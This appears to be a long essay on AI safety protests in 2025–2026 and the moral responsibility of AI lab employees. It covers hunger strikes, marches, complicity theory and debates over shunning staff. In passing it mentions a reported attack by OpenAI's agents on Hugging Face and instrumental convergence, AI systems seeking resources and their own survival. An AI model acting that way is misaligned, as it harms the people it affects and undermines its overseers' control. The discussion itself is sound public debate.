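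Critics object that a hunger strike is coercive, because anyone who refuses the demand appears to share the blame if the striker is injured or dies. That pressure comes from the threat of harm rather than the argument, so it would work just as well for a bad cause as for a good one. It may also fall on the wrong people, since employees who pass the striker every morning can feel guilty even though they have no power to commit Amodei to a meeting or Anthropic to a pause.

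The reply to the charge of coercion is that the striker harms only himself. A blockade stops employees from entering, but someone fasting beside the door leaves them free to go in. The company can refuse his demands, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, and lose only some good publicity. The strength of the charge also depends on what the striker demands and how far he is prepared to go. A meeting with Amodei would have been a small concession for Anthropic, and Reichstadter stopped before the strike killed him. The charge would be much stronger against someone who vowed to die unless a company gave up its main business.

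One critic thought coercion was irrelevant because there was no chance that Anthropic would give in to a hunger strike. The critic argued that the strike could only attract attention, mostly from people who already agreed, so it looked closer to self-harm than to legitimate protest. The strikes reached further than the critic expected, with coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, but that coverage cannot show whether they influenced anyone at Anthropic or DeepMind.

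### The marches of 2026

In 2026 the protests grew from a handful of people to hundreds. Early that year, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led the first large march, past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put peak attendance at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

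Outside DeepMind, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour, democracy and art, but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. A broad coalition can draw a crowd more easily than a group worried only about extinction, but it is less useful for persuading a particular employee. Some marchers thought most uses of AI were frivolous, and a DeepMind researcher could easily dispute that without considering whether AI might escape human control.

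Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march in March 2026, going from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported nearly 200 protesters and noted Trazzi's claim that it was the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

The marchers demanded that Amodei publicly commit to pausing AI development. Trazzi said the group's main worry was AI that could automate AI research and improve itself, and noted that the heads of the labs had acknowledged the danger. Some signs were clearly meant for people who knew the industry. One read that a pause was necessary "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", echoing the words OpenAI's board used when it fired Altman in 2023. Any OpenAI employee would have recognised the phrase, but the march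 took place on a Saturday, when many of them would have been at home.

The group marched past several labs again in July. Turnout estimates ranged from over 200 to about 400, so the protest was probably larger than the March event, though only slightly if the low estimate is right. Afterwards its members began going to Anthropic's headquarters every day, which gave them a better chance of meeting staff than a weekend march.

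In September, marchers asked lab employees to leave their jobs, a very different request from a conditional pause. A lab that agrees to a conditional pause gives up nothing until its competitors agree too, which is why Trazzi could present it as a way out of a race that no company could safely leave on its own. An employee who resigns makes a sacrifice immediately, even if everyone else stays. But employees can resign without waiting for Amodei or Altman, which gives the request a force that earlier demands lacked.

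The marchers could point to the recent example of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had resigned that month and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same week, PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. Protesters in San Francisco gathered again in October for a rally at OpenAI.

### Pull the Plug's interruptions

Pull the Plug took its protests inside industry events, where executives could not avoid them. In September 2026, one of its members climbed on a chair at a packed AI conference in London with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon on the programme. She told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were, at best, "completely incompetent". A few weeks later, activists entered an industry dinner at a hotel, where a senior executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Two of them unfurled a banner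 and shouted that they had not consented to what the companies were building, while a third filmed them. People at the event wrestled them out of the door.

Emma told the Guardian, whose report Formosa Deportiva republished, that she wanted to show people they could disrupt executives' meetings, "make them feel uncomfortable and get some answers". Interrupting a dinner is a better way to disrupt and unsettle executives than to get answers from them. They are unlikely to answer a shouted question, and the activists were out of the room too soon to hear a reply.

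They reached many more people online. The conference speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. Any engineers in the audience had to listen too, but the argument was with their bosses. Still, the group has found some sympathy inside the industry. Its organisers say one of its backers is an anonymous funder who works in AI.

### Anthropic's stock-market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest public offering on record. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and others demonstrated in New York. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported around four arrests at the San Francisco blockade. The protesters' worries ranged from a financial bubble in AI to labs doing their own research with models they could not control. Some called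 on Anthropic and its competitors to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic held that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

Coxon was in the crowd. When he resigned two months earlier, he accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". His presence made it harder to dismiss the protesters as people who did not understand the technology. It also gave Anthropic's employees a chance to talk to someone who knew what it was like to work there and to leave, though KQED does not mention any such conversation.

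Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same headquarters. A second person joined him on the second day. On his eighth day he held a sign that read "Stop doing really stupid idea", a play on the initials of recursive self-improvement. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with him at a table set with empty plates.

Callender published eight conditions and said he would end his hunger strike if any one of them were met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). His demands were much larger than Reichstadter's request for a meeting. He wanted Anthropic to stop training AI and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for an international treaty. He also asked the company to put a notice on all its products headed "AI might kill everyone", which it could do fairly cheaply. The notice would describe the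 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

Callender openly used Anthropic's reputation as leverage. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for more than 40 days. This is closer to coercion than Reichstadter's talk of an emergency, because the threat grows with the harm to Callender's body. But he also set limits. Davis reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender would stop if his health fell below thresholds he had chosen, or if he found a better use of his time. Those limits make the strike less dangerous, but Anthropic can also infer from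 them that it can probably wait.

Supporters of self-improving AI argue that if one lab stops, another lab or country will carry on, an argument many lab employees would recognise. Callender responds that governments need a treaty, so he wants Anthropic to put money into lobbying for one. He has also urged Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom and ask for a legislative session on the subject. An employee could make that call, but it is up to Anthropic's leaders to meet his demands of the company.

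Anthropic did not immediately comment on the strike. On 2 December, Callender was still outside its headquarters on his tenth day without food, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). He has said he intends to protest at OpenAI next.

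## Are employees responsible for what their lab does?

Advocates who shame lab employees and advocates who try to persuade them both assume that employees are in some sense responsible for what their company builds. Shaming requires the stronger assumption that employees deserve blame, but persuasion does not, because an employee can have good reason to change jobs without having done anything wrong so far.

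### The argument and its weak points

The argument for holding individual employees responsible has four premises:

1. Building ever more powerful AI models imposes a grave risk, perhaps of extinction, on billions of people who have not consented to it.
2. Lab employees know about the risk, or should know.
3. Their work contributes to it.
4. They could leave.

If all four are true, employees who stay share responsibility for the risk and owe other people a justification, even if nobody at the lab wants to hurt anyone and the catastrophe never happens. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, judge an act by the consequences a person could reasonably have expected beforehand. By that standard, a lab that risks everyone's lives has done wrong even if nobody is harmed.

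Critics can reject the first premise by denying that extinction is the right thing to worry about. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who see AI as humanity's saviour and people who see it as an existential threat both miss the real questions of responsibility. Even if this is right, lab employees could still be responsible for harm that AI does today.

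The second premise depends on what an employee could have found out. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for not knowing something only if they could have discovered it and should have made the effort. Few lab employees can credibly claim not to know about the warnings, because some of their own chief executives have signed one. But engineers who have read the arguments and honestly think the risk is tiny have made the effort, even if they are wrong. Some people in AI safety think engineers who avoid the subject, and so haven't made that effort, are guilty of a serious moral failing, while others think most people would do the same in that job.

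*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that money and colleagues can make it difficult for lab employees to think objectively about the risks.

Most employees can leave, but it may cost them a lot. Pay packages often reward people for staying, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, and so contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it. A researcher who would have to give up some shares has a much weaker excuse, and a receptionist with rent to pay and no savings falls somewhere in between.

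The third premise, that an employee's work contributes to the risk, is the most complicated. It depends on what counts as a contribution, whether it matters that someone else would otherwise do the job, and whether safety work reduces the risk or adds to it.

### What if faster AI saves lives?

People who want advanced AI sooner deny the first premise in another way. They accept that AI carries some risk but point out that delay kills people too. If AI speeds up medical research, many people who are ill today will die waiting for treatments that a faster industry would have found. On this view, a company that builds powerful models while working on their safety is doing roughly what it should, and its employees deserve little blame.

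A common reply is that if humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10,000 of those years, far more than a short delay would lose. This won't convince someone who cares mainly about people alive now, or who doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would affect the distant future.

The argument for speed can fail even if only living people count. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. If AI ended death, having it a year earlier would save less than 1% of the people now alive. Hurrying by a year would therefore lose more lives than it saved, on average, if it raised the chance of extinction by a full percentage point. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, hurrying could be worth it. The disagreement is mostly about how much safer a delay would make AI, and advocates who want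 to persuade an employee with this view need to address that.

Another objection is that labs have not asked the public whether it consents to this bet. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good. But sick people whom AI might help have not consented to a delay either. The objection is stronger if doing something that might kill people is worse than failing to save them, which some supporters of faster AI deny.

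### Causing, contributing, enabling and belonging

Philosophers use the word complicity for involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes it from two things that people often confuse with it. One is carrying out a wrong together, as "co-principals" who each bear full responsibility. The other is only being associated with a wrongdoer, which makes no difference to what happens. Complicity requires a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause the wrong.

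Applied to a lab, this gives four relationships. The executives who decide to train a dangerous model cause the risk, as does anyone whose work amounts to carrying out that decision. An engineer who makes the company's chips run faster contributes to the risk. A recruiter or an accountant enables it by keeping the company going, perhaps without caring what it builds. A researcher's flatmate merely belongs to the same circle. Lepora and Goodin would not call the flatmate complicit unless the friendship helped the work.

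They make blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much the person contributes, and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The teller at gunpoint has no responsibility, so the total is zero. An employee who hates the company's plans but knowingly helps with them still gets a positive score from the first half of the formula. Since extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, even a small contribution could produce a lot of blame. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the person applying the formula thinks the risk is real.

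The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks people can be accountable even when their contribution makes no difference. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz (2000) observes that individuals rarely make a difference to the worst harms of modern life. If people were accountable only for their own effects, nobody would be accountable for those harms. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which about 1,000 planes probably killed 35,000 civilians. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that 999 planes would have killed just as many, so every crew member could truthfully claim to have changed nothing. Kutz holds them accountable anyway, because they intentionally took part in what the group did.

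Lab employees intend to build a powerful model, but they don't intend to kill anyone. Kutz's principle clearly covers them if the wrong is exposing people to a serious risk without their consent. It is much less clear that the principle would make them accountable for a catastrophe they were trying to avoid. Holding them accountable also doesn't have to mean calling them murderers. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* says that nobody should accuse the Dresden bomber crews of homicide, but that we should expect them to feel regret, examine their own conduct and perhaps work for peace.

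In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) tests these ideas with the case of a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin and raises far more than he needs. No single donation was necessary, yet the donors seem liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward explains this by arguing that people can be liable for what others do on their behalf, whether or not they caused it. In a lab, this puts much of the responsibility on executives, since the engineers act on their instructions.

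### Does it matter that someone else would take the job?

Many employees could say that quitting would change nothing because the lab would hire someone else. To test this defence with invented numbers, suppose a capabilities researcher's work does 100 units of harm a year by bringing dangerous AI closer, and a replacement's work would do 90. Quitting then averts only 10 units a year. If the researcher also prevents 15 units a year by arguing against reckless decisions, and the replacement wouldn't, quitting makes things slightly worse, by 5 units a year.

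Now suppose 20 such researchers leave together. The lab hires ten replacements who each do 90 units of harm and five weaker ones who each do 60, and it cannot fill the other five posts.

| Units of harm per year | One researcher leaves | Twenty leave together |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the leavers' work would have done | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harm the replacements' work does | 90 | 1,200 |
| Harm averted | 10 | 800 |
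| Harm the leavers would have prevented by staying | 15 | 300 |
| Net result | 5 worse | 500 better |

When a group leaves together, each departure averts 40 units of harm a year instead of 10, because the lab runs out of good replacements. But a group of 20 might also achieve more inside the lab by acting together than by arguing separately. If they could prevent more than 800 units a year that way, they would do better to stay.

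80,000 Hours considers the replaceability defence weak even when applied to one person. A lab that offers someone a job probably expects better work from them than from the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. A replacement may also leave a gap elsewhere. If the replacement comes from a rival lab, and the rival can find only someone whose work does 80 units of harm, the industry as a whole does 20 units less harm, compared with a reduction of 10 at the first lab alone. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case for refusing to do harmful work, even if somebody else will do it.

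A related defence is that one researcher makes almost no difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, so one more would add only one part in 6,000. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If capabilities research as a whole added one percentage point to the chance that 8 billion people die, an equal share for each of 6,000 researchers would be about 13,000 expected deaths. A researcher who quit and was replaced by someone who did 90% as much harm would still avert about 1,300 of them. The real shares are not equal, and nobody knows the total.

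Employees who each expect the others to stay may all end up staying. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he urged other lab researchers to follow him, Fortune reported. His appeal suggests that they would achieve more by leaving together. Some decision theorists argue that you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) considers whether this would oblige Anthropic to drop out of the race. He thinks it wouldn't, because some competitors would keep racing whatever anyone else did. The argument has a similar limit for worried employees, because colleagues who think AI is safe have no reason to leave with them.

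### Is safety work at a lab harmful too?

The example assumed that safety-minded staff prevent some harm by staying. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, doubts this in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, arguing that safety researchers cannot catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. If that is right, their research would probably fail outside the labs too, so the argument casts more doubt on the research than on the employer.

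Ellen's other arguments are specifically about labs. One is that safety work helps make AI more powerful, because methods for controlling a model also make it easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. 80,000 Hours accepts part of this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has helped developers control models and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, but admits that experts disagree about which research does.

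Ellen also points out that an employer under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to other work. Ellen's example is weak because it rests on a second-hand report, which Ellen could not confirm, that Google had made DeepMind safety researchers spend part of their time on its Gemini model. There is better evidence from OpenAI, where several senior members of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, left in the spring of 2024. They complained of a lack of support, reportedly because the team had not received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

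The last argument is the charge of safetywashing. Ellen thinks looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. One reader replied that if a good safety researcher turned the job down, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the lab's use of safety for publicity would be only slightly less effective. The reader would even encourage worried people to take capabilities jobs, because an engineer who fears AI is harder to dismiss than someone whose job is to worry about it.

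Ellen thought it was a mistake to treat taking a lab job as an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and openly called the work harmful, a whole community might see that it needed to restrict the labs. Ellen also wanted insiders to blow the whistle, but knew of no lab researcher who had decided to, even though defenders of lab jobs cite access to secrets as one of the main benefits.

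80,000 Hours replied to Ellen in early 2024 that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. In its guide, it argues for safety jobs in more detail, saying that researchers inside a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and better access to decision-makers. A company's safety practices can also spread. Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to what its models can do seems to have influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours is not neutral, and it discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

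Neither side has measured the overall effect, so Ellen's claim that lab safety work is harmful on average remains unproven. But the OpenAI case shows that a safety researcher should not assume the company will keep its promises. Before accepting a job, a researcher can reasonably ask whether the lab has kept earlier promises and whether it can move staff to capabilities work against their wishes.

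### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joseph Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, mostly studying the risks of AI, when he announced that he was joining Anthropic, where he would help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. His explanation for the move is unusual because he agrees with much of the case against lab employees.

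Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic could play a major part in that, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the best available plan is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, nobody would allow companies like Anthropic to build superintelligence yet.

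He joined anyway because he expected to make things better. He thought clear guidance on Claude's character could prevent some catastrophes, though he suspected most of the danger would come from models that ignored their guidance. He also wanted to see firsthand how a lab works. He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since it can test dangerous models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He thought some individuals could do enough good there to justify joining even if that judgment was wrong.

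Carlsmith took several objections seriously. One was that Anthropic already employed a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, and he accepted that joining would add to that concentration. He negotiated the freedom to write publicly without the company's approval, except about his own work there. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could leave. One reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company when he might have to judge whether its models were safe to release.

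Another reader thought the post amounted to a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith should have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Far more people disagreed with that comment than agreed. Someone else replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently.

Lepora and Goodin think complicity is sometimes the best choice in a bad situation, according to the review *On Complicity and Compromise, Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, so their view could allow a decision like Carlsmith's. The review's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. A person in that position still "has a case to answer", and Carlsmith has at least tried to answer it. His answer depends on a prediction that his work will reduce the danger. If it does, the people at risk have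 little reason to blame him for taking the job without their consent.

### Executives, researchers and office staff

Executives carry the most responsibility. Lepora and Goodin distinguish "plan-makers", who help to design a wrongful plan, from "plan-takers", who follow it. They imagine two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one who helps decide to build it and one who does a technical job for pay. Both are complicit, but they play very different roles. A lab's chief executive makes the plan, knows the warnings and could slow the work down. An executive's best defence is that rivals would continue anyway, which is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company.

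A capabilities researcher usually has less say over the plan but directly helps carry it out. Researchers who choose a project's direction also help make the plan. 80,000 Hours expects making models larger, with more computing power and data, to hasten dangerous AI more than building applications on existing ones, so two engineers at the same company can contribute very different amounts. Many capabilities researchers at Anthropic think they are helping the most responsible lab stay ahead. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin rejects that defence and argues that Anthropic's participation in the race makes everyone likely to die sooner. He tells people not to do capabilities work there but doesn't take a strong position on alignment work.

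Of all lab employees, safety researchers have the best claim that their work reduces the risk, though they also lend the company credibility. Some advocates still condemn them along with other staff, as *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people...* does. That treats finding a dangerous flaw in a model as equivalent to making the model more powerful. A safety researcher who never objects when the company ignores such findings has a weaker defence.

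80,000 Hours puts HR and operations in the same category as capabilities research, because their main effect is to make the company more successful. It recommends avoiding all of these jobs unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. This is sensible career advice but a poor way to assign blame. An office manager affects the model only through many other people's decisions, and is probably easier to replace than a senior researcher. Office staff may also have had less reason to study the technical arguments. They still know whom they work for, so they bear some responsibility, but the case for blaming them is much weaker.

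## Should advocates shame or shun lab employees?

Advocates who want to shame or shun lab employees often argue that anyone who truly believed a lab was risking everyone's lives would stop treating its staff as ordinary colleagues. The fullest debate about this took place in 2025, in the comments under an essay that recommended neither shaming nor shunning.

### A case for courage

In June 2025 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urged people to say what they believe about AI instead of something milder. He argued that listeners pick up on social cues, so someone who seems ashamed of fearing extinction teaches others to find that fear shameful. His main evidence was the response to a blunt book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about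 seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

Those endorsements suggest that outsiders will listen to a plain warning about a technology, but they don't show how lab employees react when someone condemns them. Soares also defined courage as naming the real problem, which people can do politely. One of his examples was a developer who admits that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence but builds it anyway, expecting to do it better than others would. Soares thought the action perhaps a bit cowardly, but he called the statement courageous if the speaker meant it.

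### Miller's proposal

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, agreed with the essay but thought that honesty about the technical danger was not enough. He wanted advocates to call people evil when they do evil things, and to stigmatise and ostracise those who lead AI companies, work for them, fund them, lobby for them or defend them on social media. He included employees in safety jobs, whose work he dismissed as public relations.

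Miller's first reason was that people blame other people and rarely blame abstractions such as competition between companies. He argued that if advocates say a company is endangering everyone's children and then go to parties with its engineers, listeners will conclude that the danger isn't real. He suspected that advocates held back because many lab employees were their friends, housemates or old classmates.

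He also thought laws against dangerous AI would fail without stigma. Police or soldiers would have to enforce a ban against people with strong reasons to break it, and Miller doubted they would do so unless they already thought building superintelligence was wrong. He pointed to the campaigns against slavery, landmines, and chemical and biological weapons, which all made a practice shameful as well as illegal.

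These examples persuaded one reader to take the idea seriously, but the reader still had two objections. First, campaigns against weapons and other harmful technologies had mostly targeted companies, executives and politicians, so nobody really knew how targeting researchers would turn out. Second, the reader argued that extreme stigma tends to come late, once most people already share the view behind it. Where most people are vegetarian, disapproval may discourage the few who eat meat, but a small minority that calls everyone else a murderer mostly damages its own reputation.

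Miller replied that people worried about AI are already the majority and just don't know it. The reader had seen a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. That is a lot of support for taking the risk seriously, but people can want the government to reduce a danger without thinking that the engineers who create it are evil.

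Miller did offer employees a way back. He said that after intense shame, months of despair and social ostracism, advocates should let them redeem themselves by exposing their former employers, telling the public what they had seen and joining the campaign against superintelligence. He is right that stigmatised employees need a way back, because people who will be outcasts either way have little reason to leave. But confidentiality agreements can make it risky to speak out, and Miller offered nothing to employees who simply resign and find other work. Employees who expect months of punishment before any welcome also have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts.

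Miller's strategy is non-violent. He had already set it out in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, which describes a movement working through culture, politics and the economy. That essay gave the movement up to 20 years to gather enough support to slow AI development. By 2025 Miller thought there was much less time, which helps explain why he was ready to give up on gentler methods.

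### Condemning the work or the person

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave the most useful reply. He agreed that the dispute was moral as well as technical, and he was willing to tell employees that their work is evil, that their company's goal is among the worst possible, or that they will be responsible for everyone's deaths if they ignore expert warnings. But he would not usually call the employees themselves evil, and reserved that label for a few people, including anyone who had thought about human extinction and endorsed it.

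His reason was that the label escalates the conflict, cuts off conversation, and makes it harder for a person to change their views, friends and self-image gradually. The table applies the distinction to four things an advocate might say.

| What the advocate says | What it condemns | What the employee can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| "Training this model puts people in danger without their consent." | The work | Dispute the danger, change jobs or leave |
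| "Your company broke its safety promise." | The company | Press managers to keep the promise |
| "You took this job without reading the warnings." | A choice | Read them, or show that they already have |
| "You are evil." | The person | Very little, except to reject the accuser |

Benson-Tilsen's distinction therefore has a practical effect, because people who are told their work is harmful can respond by quitting, while quitting wouldn't answer the charge that they are evil. In another comment, Benson-Tilsen guessed that many people who push AI forward can't imagine a good future after it arrives, and argued that they need to see an attractive alternative. An advocate who has called them evil would have trouble persuading them of one.

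Miller accepted that his approach would polarise people and said he wanted it to. Advocates had talked politely with AI developers for a decade, and some had joined the companies to nudge them towards safety, yet AI capabilities were still advancing faster than AI safety. He thought it was better to force people to choose sides while advocates still had some moral and social influence.

Another commenter condemned the work as harshly as Miller did but objected to his wording. They thought a body like the United Nations could reasonably try to imprison almost everyone at the big AI companies for racing to build doomsday machines. But they were unsure about the character of many of those people, and pointed out that most people in prison aren't evil either. They preferred to say that the employees were committing an atrocity, because they thought this was accurate and wanted to keep the ability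 to speak precisely when the stakes were high.

A capabilities researcher at Anthropic defended most lab staff, saying they range from people of ordinary character with a vague story about doing good to highly principled people trying to improve the world. The researcher suggested criticising specific acts instead, such as breaking a commitment, taking a position that contradicts their stated principles or hiding their real beliefs to win favour. Miller called this special pleading. He replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year while superintelligence could kill about 8 billion, so AI workers look better than tobacco workers only because society hasn't yet stigmatised them.

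The comparison shows how much could be at stake, but not what kind of person takes the job. Tobacco companies sell a product with well-established harms, while the harm from superintelligence is still a prediction. But the researcher also estimated a roughly 25% chance that their own work was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake, while believing that it reduced the risk overall. People who could be harmed by such a mistake have good reason to demand an explanation, even from someone who means well.

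### An OpenAI researcher answers

Commenters arguing over the word "evil" soon brought up Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. One used him to argue that a person can be evil in one role and decent elsewhere. Another quoted a description of the "banality of evil" as careerism without moral reflection, and hinted that it also fit lab employees.

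Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, then joined the discussion as one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise. Much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust, and he found the comparison abhorrent. He said the thread did not make him want to talk to people who held such views, whether or not they boycotted him. He added that he worked on alignment because he took the risk from AI very seriously, and followed the forum because he was open to people who disagreed with him.

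The replies were divided. One participant regretted that the comparison was hinted at rather than stated, because an attack should be open enough for its target to answer. The person who made the hint stood by it. Someone else had little sympathy for Barak, and argued that if the fears about AI are even roughly right, it is hard to avoid concluding that lab employees are committing the greatest atrocity in history. This participant did respect some people at the labs, all of whom accepted that their mistakes could do unprecedented harm.

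Barak's reaction is some of the most direct evidence in the debate, because he is the kind of employee advocates might hope to persuade. It is only one person's reaction, though, and much of his anger was about a comparison that Miller had not made. But Barak also doubted that the tactic itself would work, and thought radicals often delay the causes they support. The thread also showed that once advocates start arguing about who is evil, they can't easily control which comparisons other people add.

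Soares thought it was relevant to ask whether someone who privately believes that AI development is evil lacks courage if they don't say so. But he considered what makes a contributor evil a tangent, and warned that asking whether AI company staff are evil would drag the discussion into pointless controversy.

### Elmore's case for shunning

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued for shunning more directly than Miller. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, published in April, Elmore (2025) told frontier lab employees who hoped to influence their companies that they were "deluded" and should quit. She acknowledged it would be hard to give up the money, the prestige and the hope of fixing the problem from inside.

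Elmore also wrote *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, a farewell to the effective altruism community. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked at an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them. Lab employees could still contact her if they had damaging information to share or needed help leaving. She admitted to a kind of hypocrisy, since she had been telling people they couldn't change AI companies from within while she tried to change effective altruism from within.

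Part of Elmore's argument is that friendship affects judgement. People tend to think they influence their friends more than their friends influence them, which can't be true of everyone. An advocate who spends weekends with lab employees may start to find the company's excuses reasonable, or tone down a public criticism to avoid awkwardness. Elmore reminded readers that many people who now trusted Anthropic had once trusted OpenAI.

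She also argues that welcoming lab employees at AI safety parties and conferences gives them respectability. They can feel that they belong to the effort to prevent a catastrophe while they help a company that may cause one. People were complaining that the community treats capabilities work as an ordinary career before Elmore's posts. One reader, who doubted Elmore's conclusion but thought she might be right, said that people fail to speak out against lab jobs mainly because of conformity and fear of social risk.

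The replies showed that Elmore's criticism risked alienating supporters of her own cause. One person who objected had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing, and thought she was wrong to write off people like them. Another donor agreed that some members of the community increased the risk by working on AI development but thought it unfair to blame everyone. A reader cited a survey of the forum's users in which 13% wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence and 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, while only 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. One answer was that Elmore was mainly criticising people who feared AI but stayed friendly with the labs anyway.

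In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore recalls that she was a leader in effective altruism for ten years before her work on PauseAI forced her to leave her job and eventually the community. Yet she wrote that message because she thought PauseAI and effective altruism had a lot in common and should work together. Wanting to work together is compatible with shunning lab employees, but it is hard to reconcile with rejecting everyone who still knows some.

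People who worry about their friends' influence can also take less drastic steps. One commenter, who took no side on Elmore's claim that nobody should work for the labs, asked whether employees could protect their judgement by living well below their salaries, keeping close friends outside the company and announcing in advance what would make them leave. Advocates could take similar precautions, such as asking a colleague with no friends at a lab to review what they write about that lab. If those precautions fail, advocates have a stronger reason to distance themselves, but they can step back from a friendship without announcing that all lab employees should be ashamed.

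### Three questions in one

People in these arguments often treated an answer to one of three questions as if it settled the others: whether lab employees deserve blame, whether it is fair to express that blame by shaming or shunning them, and whether doing so helps to prevent a catastrophe. An employee can deserve blame even when it would be wrong to shame them publicly, and a tactic can work very well against someone who has done nothing wrong.

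### Is the blame deserved?

Employees' responsibility depends on what they know, how they contribute and whether they could leave. In an older Twitter exchange, a critic said people building artificial general intelligence were reckless because they knew about the risk and carried on. One reply was that many of them did not really know, because nobody had made the case for the danger clearly enough to convince someone who didn't already accept it.

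Lab employees have a weaker excuse for not knowing about the danger now that lab leaders have acknowledged it in public. But condemning someone for knowingly risking human extinction assumes that they believe the warnings, when they may only have heard them.

The advocate may also be wrong. An accusation would be unjust if the risk had never been serious or if the employee's work had reduced it, though the world's survival alone wouldn't make it unjust. One participant in the Soares thread feared making such an unjust accusation, and felt that anyone who wrongly calls a person evil owes them something substantial afterwards, because they have told everyone else to distrust that person.

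Miller answered that moral courage always carries this danger. If advocates refuse to accuse anyone for fear of being wrong, he argued, people will see that they aren't confident about the risk. But advocates can also show confidence by making sacrifices themselves, as Elmore did when she left her job, and this is stronger evidence of sincerity than a willingness to impose sacrifices on others.

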